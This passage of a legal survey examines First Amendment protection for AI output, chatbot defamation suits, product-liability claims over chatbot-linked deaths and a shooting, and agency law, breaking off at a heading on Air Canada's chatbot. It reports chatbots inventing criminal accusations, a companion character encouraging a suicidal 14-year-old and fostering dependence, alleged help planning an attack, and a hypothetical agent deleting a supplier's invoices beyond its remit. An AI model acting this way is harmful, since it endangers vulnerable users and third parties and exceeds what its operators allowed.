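Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, worries that strict scrutiny would make safety laws harder to uphold. Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from explaining how to make the nerve agent VX. Developers cannot control output precisely, and users can often trick a model into giving a forbidden answer. The legislature might therefore also penalise help with tear gas or rat poison, to leave a margin for error. A court applying strict scrutiny could strike down those extra penalties as too broad, while intermediate scrutiny would probably allow them.

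### Creators, listeners and users

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects what AI systems generate. They offer three arguments, and a company would need to win on only one of them.

One argument for treating AI output as speech relies on the rights of the AI's creators. Corporations have speech rights, and AI companies shape a model's output by choosing its training data and correcting it with human feedback, much as a newspaper publisher shapes articles by hiring reporters and setting procedures. On this view, the model's output is indirectly the company's speech. Volokh and colleagues have doubts about this argument themselves. Companies also influence what they publish by firing staff, and the First Amendment surely doesn't protect every dismissal. And no one at the company has seen, or even foreseen,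 most of what its chatbot writes.

They think the argument from listeners is the strongest. The First Amendment protects "speech", not only speakers, and its main purposes, democratic self-government and the search for truth, depend on what people can hear and read. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience. Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though courts sometimes hold that the dead have no constitutional rights. If readers' interests are enough in those cases, a chatbot's lack of rights should not matter.

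Users are also speakers, since they research, draft and edit their own writing with AI. Several appeals courts protect the recording of police officers in public because the person filming can then show the footage to others, and Volokh and colleagues see a chatbot as a tool similar to the camera.

The best example offered by those who favor First Amendment protection for AI output is a state law that restricts output critical of the government. It is hard to imagine a court upholding such a law on the ground that no human wrote the criticism. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* calls the hunt for a human speaker a "misguided side quest" and points out that courts have protected messages as bland as recipes and instruction manuals. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) likewise argues that the text's effect on the reader matters, not its origin.

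### Salib's reply

Salib accepts that AI output resembles speech and deserves some protection, but denies that it is anyone's protected speech. Developers build chatbots to be able to say almost anything, including things the developers would reject. Users ask questions because they want something they have not thought of, so the answer is no more their speech than a friend's answer would be. A corporation's rights come only from the people in it, so if none of them has a right in the output, the corporation has none either.

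Salib argues that listeners' rights are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom Stanford had invited, but the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without applying strict scrutiny. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this was only because the case concerned immigration. Salib responds by citing *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and the Court again deferred to the government.

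However, judges give officials unusual latitude at borders and in prisons. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) best fits reading at home. It concerned a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court struck the law down because of the recipients' rights, although the senders were foreign governments. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy, since people had to identify themselves as readers of propaganda. That reading is possible, but Volokh and colleagues' is closer to what the Court wrote. Their argument is therefore strong for political ideas but weaker for instructions for making a nerve agent, which contribute little to democratic debate.

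Others reach Salib's conclusion for different reasons. Austin and Levy (2025) argue that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying when he says it, and no one knows a chatbot's answer in advance. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the models have no intent to communicate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that a model's output is not speech merely because someone receives it, but that a person who uses a model to amplify their own message keeps their protection.

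In *Constructing AI Speech*, Kaminski and Jones (2024) question why intent should matter so much. They argue that each area of law constructs AI in its own way, depending on what it regulates and why. The First Amendment concerns speech and speakers, so a machine without human intent is a puzzle. The lack of intent causes no difficulty for consumer protection law, which concerns businesses and their customers, risk regulation, which concerns complex systems that can hurt people, or content moderation law, which concerns platforms.

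This is a good reason for legislators to write AI laws as consumer or risk regulation, but doing so does not exempt those laws from the First Amendment, because the Constitution overrides statutes. A company subject to a consumer protection rule about what its chatbot says can still argue that the rule restricts speech, and a court will have to address that argument.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Speech law handles defamation better than any other harm. The claimant must prove a false statement of fact, its publication to at least one other person, some degree of fault, and usually damage. Protecting AI output as speech would not abolish these claims. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) and *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) both favour protection and accept that defamation law still applies.

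Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought what was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Walters's brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia (2025) dates the events to 3 May 2023. Fred Riehl, a journalist writing about a lawsuit that did not involve Walters, pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the full document, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. He tried again, and it produced a summary that described the complaint as accusing Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl did not believe it, checked, and never published the accusation.

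Walters sued in 2023. OpenAI failed to have the case dismissed in January 2024, and later asked for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure, which would require him to prove actual malice. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes this to the warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and to Riehl's admission that he had not believed the summary. She also found no negligence. Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew would make mistakes, but in her view that amounted to strict liability. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to show actual malice, and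 he could not, as Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports. He had not suffered any actual loss either. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, stresses that OpenAI won on several independent grounds.

The ruling gives AI companies only limited protection. Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader who had the real complaint in front of him. A landlord who asked a chatbot about a prospective tenant might believe a false answer and reject the tenant, who might never find out why. The ruling also came from a single trial judge, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

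### Later suits and the problem of fault

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim. He alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, but he dropped that case.

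Private claimants do not have to prove actual malice. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, so it may be able to prove the damage that Walters could not.

Fault remains hard to prove in all these cases. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million falsely accuses a named person of a crime. The company can work out that its chatbot makes about a thousand false accusations a day, but nobody there knows about any particular one. The actual malice test was designed for a newspaper editor who reads a story and either doubts it or does not. Applied to the chatbot, it lets the company avoid liability for errors it can be sure are happening, because it doesn't know which answers contain them. A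 complaint can alert the company to a false accusation, but only to the one it describes.

Starbuck has found an unusual way around this, because he says the chatbot itself told him that Google had deliberately engineered bias against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory, which Adams called "sensational" but would not disregard before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's statement seems to be weak evidence, since Starbuck is suing because the chatbot makes things up. Google's internal records would be much better proof, and the ruling gives him a chance to ask for them.

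In an article excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Nina Brown suggests borrowing from product liability, either as a separate claim or as a way to assess fault within a defamation case. A court could then ask whether a thousand false accusations a day is more than a reasonable design would produce. This would solve the problem of the missing speaker, but when the plaintiff is a public figure it would conflict with the actual malice rule, which state judges cannot relax because the Supreme Court based it on the Constitution.

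### Challenges to state AI laws

A dispute in Minnesota may settle what state of mind a legislature must require for liability. In 2026, the state passed a law against "nudification", the use of AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to do this. The company is liable whether or not it knew.

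Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification". The judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). He later refused to suspend the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. The case has since reached the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

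xAI has a respectable argument. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because a cautious bookseller would then stock only books he had read. An AI company that faced $500,000 per image might similarly block medical drawings and ordinary swimwear. Mike Masnick, who condemns nudification apps, still calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" in Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*. But a bookseller cannot rewrite the books, whereas xAI designs the generator and can test its filters. The victims are also real people who never agreed to appear in the pictures.

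Laws against election deepfakes have done worse in court, since they restrict political speech. A judge issued an injunction against Montana's law over viewpoint discrimination, meaning the law favoured one side of an argument. In the opinion article *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, Manney (2026) complains that the state made criticism part of the offence.

Disclosure rules are usually easier to defend, because a label adds information and lets people keep speaking. Volokh and colleagues suggest that some may be constitutional for AI, particularly if its output is protected because listeners benefit from it. The label still has to be reasonable. California's 2024 law on election deepfakes allowed parody only with a disclaimer as large as the biggest text in the video. A federal judge found that the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen for a satirist who had imitated Kamala Harris's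 voice. He blocked nearly all of the law but let stand a requirement for spoken disclaimers in audio recordings.

Rules for companion chatbots include both disclosure requirements and limits on what the chatbot may say. California requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind children every three hours. A court would probably treat that as a factual disclosure. A ban on flattery, like the one in China's companion rules, would depend on what the chatbot said and so would invite strict scrutiny. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that limits on companion chatbots fail that test. The argument is weaker for children, since the state has a strong interest in protecting them, but a legislature would still have to show that a milder rule would not work.

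### Code and model weights

Some developers would go further and claim protection for the model itself, whatever it generates. The argument comes from disputes about encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a licence under US export rules to publish an encryption program. He argued that source code is a language in which programmers exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, or censorship in advance. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

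Code performs tasks as well as expressing ideas. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did rather than the information it conveyed to a reader.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify the model, which resembles the exchange of ideas in Bernstein's case. But Bernstein wrote his program, and other programmers could read it. As Salib points out, no human writes a model's weights, and they are far too complex for anyone to interpret. So a licensing law for the most dangerous models would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most, if the state based the law on what the models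 can do. The case for protection would be much stronger if the state tried to stop a researcher from publishing a paper about how such a model works.

### Weighing expression in Europe

European judges apply a more flexible test to these questions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as impart it, which supports the listeners' argument. States may restrict that freedom by law if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as protecting the reputation of others. Courts then weigh expression against competing rights, especially the right to private life, without fixed levels of scrutiny. Aswad (2026) extends the American debate about AI output to the international right to freedom of expression in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*.

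The two legal systems can treat similar falsehoods very differently. The Munich judges held that AI Overviews are Google's own words. They did not need to ask what anyone at Google had known, because German law requires no fault for an injunction. Walters would have had a better chance of getting the statement stopped in Germany, though probably not of getting money. In *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, Stanciuc (2026) thinks the Munich ruling could affect every AI answer engine.

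### Design choices and silent actions

If a state makes AI companies pay for "harmful" answers about abortion, a First Amendment court would first consider the harm to public debate. Other legal categories can miss that harm. A product liability court, for example, can count the users whom a false alarm interrupts, but it has no obvious way to measure harm to public debate.

A weakness of treating AI output as speech is that courts examine statements one at a time. In Scott Winters's case, a judge could ask whether ChatGPT's statement that his symptoms were "not something dangerous" was false. It may be more useful to ask why ChatGPT's reminders to see a doctor became rarer. Product and negligence claims can address that question, but the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* notes that they too generally raise First Amendment issues when they target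 output. Claimants therefore have a reason to focus on problems that do not depend on what the AI says, such as missing age checks.

AI agents raise a different problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system chooses the targets, writes thousands of attack messages and posts them. If a state banned this, voters could claim a right to read the messages, even though no person had written them.

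When the bookkeeping agent deletes a supplier's invoices, its model also generates text, but that text is a command that only a database receives. A court would have no listener's rights to protect, and the shop is not trying to say anything. A state could therefore require human approval for such commands with little First Amendment risk. But the supplier could not sue for defamation, because the agent made no statement about the supplier.

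The First Amendment could still matter if the state required the company to report the deletion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because doing so would compel them to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to report that an agent had deleted a stranger's records would be much more factual and would probably survive a challenge, but a duty to publish the company's opinion of how likely its models are to escape human control would be more vulnerable.

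## Chatbot deaths and violence: product or speech?

In 1988 two mushroom hunters relied on a book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and the court had to decide whether words can be a defective product. Judges now face the same question in cases where chatbot users have died or killed someone.

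### Mushrooms, charts and horseradish

In the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), Judge Joseph Sneed wrote that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and their expression are not. He accepted that strict liability prevents some innovation in tyres and insecticides, but thought it much worse to lose ideas because authors were afraid to write about felling trees or keeping bees. He also refused to make an exception for instruction books about dangerous activities, because he could not see how to limit it.

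The hunters' best argument concerned aeronautical charts. Several courts had held that charts are products, so a chartmaker is strictly liable if a wrong altitude causes a crash. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. A compass is defective if it explodes in someone's hand, but also if it "malfunctions and leads you over a cliff". The test is whether people use the thing as an instrument or read it for its ideas. Sneed suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong with the compass, and that description would fit a bookkeeping agent that deletes the wrong records.

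The distinction between the encyclopedia and a chart is weaker than it sounds, because the hunters used the book much as a pilot uses a chart, to identify what was in front of them. Mass production doesn't distinguish them either, since every copy of the encyclopedia was the same.

The hunters' negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. This part of the ruling should help chatbot companies less, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, whereas OpenAI trained the model that answered Winters.

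European law reached a similar result by different reasoning. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A defect must be in the product's inherent characteristics, which include its presentation and use, and the advice was about horseradish, not the newspaper. The Court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. The reader could still sue for fault under national law. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result but not with all the arguments.

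The new product liability directive keeps this rule. It counts software as a product but not information, and its recitals give the content of media files and e-books as examples of information. OpenAI can therefore argue that a paragraph of medical advice is not a product, even though ChatGPT is. An injured user can reply that the *Kronen-Zeitung* would be the same newspaper with a different column in it, whereas a chatbot exists to produce answers. A tendency to produce dangerous answers therefore looks like an inherent characteristic of the chatbot. No court has decided this, because the directive does not yet apply.

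### The death of Sewell Setzer

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the first major American ruling on these questions for chatbots. At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that claimant Megan Garcia's allegations were true.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and it was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024. The characters pause as if typing and say things like "uhm", and many insist they are real people. Sewell talked to one described as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual.

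According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He gave up basketball, spent more time alone in his room and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

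On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he would come home to it. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed an earlier conversational model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left to start Character Technologies, and Google later supplied it with computing power. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both men.

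### What the judge decided

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed all but one of Garcia's claims to proceed, including strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The exception was intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct had been directed at Sewell, not his mother.

Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. But a Florida court had allowed a product claim over the Lyft taxi app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone, because the claim was about how the app worked, not any idea in it. Conway applied the same reasoning to Character.AI, finding it a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that conversations may have harmed Sewell,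 but that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

The company's speech defense relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbots generate. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for them, much as a court had once let a beer seller defend young men's right to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how the two were alike.

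She also drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had suggested that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove certain posts, the algorithm carries out a human choice, but that this might not be true if the platform lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case.

Conway did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, that the app was defective, or that it caused Sewell's death. She also left open whether the sexual conversations broke a Florida law on simulating sex online with children, and whether her court had authority over the two founders.

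The judge's treatment of Google could affect more companies than her remarks about speech. She found that Google could be liable as a component maker and for aiding Character Technologies, if it knew that the product was dangerous. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman worries that this could make anyone who licenses a model strictly liable for whatever another firm builds with it. The order is somewhat narrower than that, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app.

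### The objections to the order

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported the request. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever tool is used. Like Volokh and colleagues, FIRE relies on the rights of both developers and users. If a person dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character talked to a fan, nobody would doubt that this was speech.

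The brief also identifies a problem for claimants in general if a chatbot's output is not speech. Defamation requires a false statement, so such output could not defame anyone, and Robby Starbuck's claim against Google would fail.

In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), Clay Calvert objects to the use of Barrett's opinion. Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software removes other people's posts, but Conway had to decide whether users have a right to receive new text. Calvert also thinks calling the app defective changes little, because the case depends on whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

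These criticisms of the speech ruling seem right, since the order gives little reason to doubt that coherent sentences are speech. But Garcia could lose the speech argument and still have a case. A court can accept that the conversations are protected and also hold that a company should have checked whether it was offering them to a 14-year-old.

Garcia makes a version of this argument in her filings. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that the company could program its chatbots not to abuse children, and that a small notice that the characters make everything up was not an effective warning. In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

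Goldman rejects even this narrower approach. He calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in it "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also regards design as part of the developer's expression. FIRE quotes a federal judge in Illinois who made a similar point in a case about addictive video games. The judge wrote that telling a company to fix its features without changing the content is like forbidding novelists to end chapters on cliffhangers.

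Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks online. About a month after his post, the Supreme Court weakened that argument by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The First Amendment therefore does not rule out every online age-check requirement, though the ruling does not settle what companion apps must do.

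### A settlement and a bankruptcy

No appeals court reviewed Conway's order. The parties reported in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the evidence. Other judges can adopt her reasoning but do not have to.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* notes that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December the company said a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

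American bankruptcy law normally halts private lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and anyone owed compensation has to share what is left with other creditors. That makes Conway's ruling on Google more valuable to claimants, since Google can pay. Governments can generally keep enforcing safety laws against a bankrupt company, so Pennsylvania's suit over the fake psychiatrist may continue even if private claims stop.

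### The social media cases

Conway took her distinction mainly from the Lyft case, but judges had drawn a similar one in litigation over social media. Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of the California state cases, had dismissed product claims because a platform is not a static thing, but she let negligence claims proceed. Because of Section 230, she separated what users post from the companies' conduct in designing their services. Endless scrolling and constant notifications can keep a teenager online whatever the posts are about.

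On 25 March 2026 a jury in that litigation found against Meta over the design of its service. The judge had refused to call the service a product, but the claimant had argued negligence, which evidently allowed the jury to examine the design without that label. The verdict does not bind other courts, and higher courts may still reject Kuhl's distinction.

The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to chatbots than to Instagram, where users write the posts and Meta designs the feed. On Character.AI, one model both generates the messages and makes them hard to stop reading. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* points out that Section 230 is one of the main differences between the two kinds of case. Section 230 bars claims against Instagram over the content itself, but it probably doesn't bar such claims against chatbot companies. People suing chatbot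 companies still separate design from content mainly because of the First Amendment and the rule that ideas are not products.

### Sorting one complaint

Conway sorted some of Garcia's allegations into those about content and those about design. A reader can check her sorting by asking whether an allegation would still make sense if the characters had talked about something else, such as chess.

| Allegation | Category | If the conversations had been about chess |
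|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Still a complaint, but a much weaker one |
| Users had no way to report problems | Design | Unchanged |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design, according to Conway | Pointless, because there would be nothing to exclude |
| Characters appeared to type, and said "uhm" | Design, according to Conway | Unchanged, although "uhm" is part of the text |
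| Characters insisted they were real people | Not sorted: it concerns words, but many characters did it | Unchanged |
| Characters had sexual conversations with a child | Content | Gone |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Gone |

Only the reporting mechanism is wholly independent of what the characters said. An age check matters because some content is unsuitable for children, and a filter needs a definition of what to block. Goldman is therefore right that one cannot describe most of these defects without mentioning content. The distinction can still be useful, because a court can order an age check without deciding which ideas adults may read, but it can hardly order a character to be less romantic without judging the conversation.

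This suggests looking at the remedy, which is a more practical test than Conway's. If the company could fix the problem without anyone choosing among ideas, the claim is mostly about design. Conway's reasoning, that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the design, would cover too much, since every harmful passage in a book was only possible because a publisher printed it.

### "It encouraged him" and "it kept him talking"

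If Sewell had spent the same hours discussing chess with an equally absorbing chatbot, he might still have lost sleep, fallen behind at school and given up basketball. Those harms can follow from a design that holds a child's attention, and a claimant could prove them without showing that any single message was wrong.

His death is harder to explain in that way. The complaint relies on the last messages, where the character asked him to come home. He might have lived if the character had urged him to talk to his mother, but also if the app had turned him away at 14 or ended the conversation when he first mentioned suicide. The law allows an injury to have more than one cause, so Garcia could base her claim on a missing safeguard even if the character's words were also a cause.

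The two claims become inseparable when the words themselves hold the user's attention. The Daenerys character asked Sewell to "stay loyal to me" and not to take an interest in other women. That request is both a statement and a way of keeping him in the app. A feed can hold a teenager's attention with an endless scroll, but a companion chatbot does it largely by being affectionate, and its developer can train it to be more so.

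The best evidence of such a design would be a pattern across many conversations. If a company tested two versions of its model and released the one that produced more messages begging users to stay, a court could examine that choice much as it would examine a decision to add endless scrolling. The novelist in the Illinois judge's comparison does not test cliffhangers on each reader and adjust the next chapter. But an order to reduce those messages would still change the chatbot's output, and the company could challenge it under the First Amendment. A claim based on training is therefore stronger than one based on a single message, but weaker than one based on a missing age check.

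Claimants therefore have a reason to emphasise age checks and reporting tools, even if they think the conversations caused most of the harm. A jury would learn a lot about the safeguards the company left out, but perhaps less about why the model generated such messages for a child.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The law firm Anderson Kill describes *Raine*, *Garcia* and *Peralta*, another case against Character Technologies, as a first wave of claims that test whether AI software is a product.

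The comparison with video games is weaker in *Raine* because ChatGPT was not playing a fictional lover. Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversation. If that is true, OpenAI could already detect the danger, which makes it easier to propose a safer design. That design would depend on reading what Adam wrote, but it would not require a judge to decide which opinions ChatGPT may express.

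Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in San Francisco on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. None of these cases has yet resolved whether a chatbot's conversation can be a product defect.

### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also said that ChatGPT merely provided factual information, as Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply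 that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

The distinction between design and content helps her less than it helped Garcia. She does not need to show that ChatGPT was too engaging, and an age check would have made no difference to an adult gunman. If the answers were ordinary facts about a campus or a weapon, each might have been harmless to almost anyone else who asked. The danger lay in what the questions revealed together. Her most promising design argument is probably that OpenAI should have built a system to detect that danger. A court would then have to decide how much a company must monitor private conversations and whom it should tell, questions that neither product law nor speech law readily answers.

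Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have also sued OpenAI, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. WNYC counted more than 20 suits against the company over harm allegedly connected with ChatGPT.

### Florida's own lawsuit

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's design. Attorney General James Uthmeier also sued Sam Altman, who, according to the complaint, "personally directed" the design and safety policies. The complaint cites both Adam Raine's death and the university shooting, as the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

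Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state presents ChatGPT mainly as a design problem. According to the Miami Herald, it says OpenAI built the chatbot to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" so that people would keep using it and paying for it.

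The deception counts avoid much of the difficulty in *Garcia*. The first page of the complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and disputes it in a footnote. This is the company's own claim about its product, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The state can try to prove the claim false with internal documents, without first settling whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. Garcia's deception claim was more open to a First Amendment defense because it relied partly on characters saying they were human, which Goldman regards as part of the entertainment.

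A state can also sue without waiting for a particular family to come forward. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for claimants in both social media and chatbot cases, says in *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* that an attorney general can act for the general population. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's complaint to guide other claimants and show legislators which alleged problems they might prohibit. It could do that even if the state loses.

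Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he announced it on 21 April 2026 and accused ChatGPT of acting as an accomplice by giving the gunman advice on weapons, timing and location. His office has demanded OpenAI's policies on training its models to handle threats, and he is considering whether the company could be criminally liable. An accomplice normally has to intend to help with the crime, and showing that an app lacked a safeguard does not prove intent. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had that intent, or persuade a court to attribute ChatGPT's actions to the company.

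## AI as an agent

Agency law determines who is liable when one person acts through another. Suppose the shop in the bookkeeping example had hired a human bookkeeper instead of software, and he had used the supplier's password to delete its invoices. The supplier would sue the shop, and the court would ask what the shop had authorised and whether the bookkeeper was doing his job at the time, neither of which is at issue in a product claim.

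### How legal agency works

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) collects the American rules. An agency relationship begins when a principal consents to another person acting on its behalf and under its control, and that person accepts or simply does the work. They need no written contract, and the relationship is still agency if they call it something else.

A legal agent can bind the principal within the limits of its authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants it to do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent is allowed to do, because of something the principal said or did. If a shop gives its bookkeeper the title of purchasing manager, it may have to pay for stock it had privately forbidden him to order.

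In return, the legal agent owes the principal loyalty. He may not secretly take a commission from a supplier or use the shop's information for his own benefit. He must also take reasonable care, stay within his authority and tell the shop what it would want to know.

If a bookkeeper injures an outsider, vicarious liability depends on whether he is an employee, meaning a legal agent whose principal has the right to control how he works. Even then, the employer is not liable for wrongs he commits in an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. The bookkeeper remains personally liable.

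According to a comment in the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or a legal agent, and a person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties. That includes companies but not computer programs, which are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The rule applies even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. It has a practical basis, since a program can't consent to serve anyone and a court can't make it pay for disloyalty.

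People who call AI an agent in the legal sense may therefore mean any of three things:

- the AI system is itself a legal agent;
- the company that supplies it is a legal agent of its customers;
- the AI system is not a legal agent, but the law should treat it as if it were one.

Current American law rules out the claim about the system itself. The claim about the supplier raises an ordinary question about a company, and the last claim is mostly a proposal for reform.

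### Air Canada's chatbot

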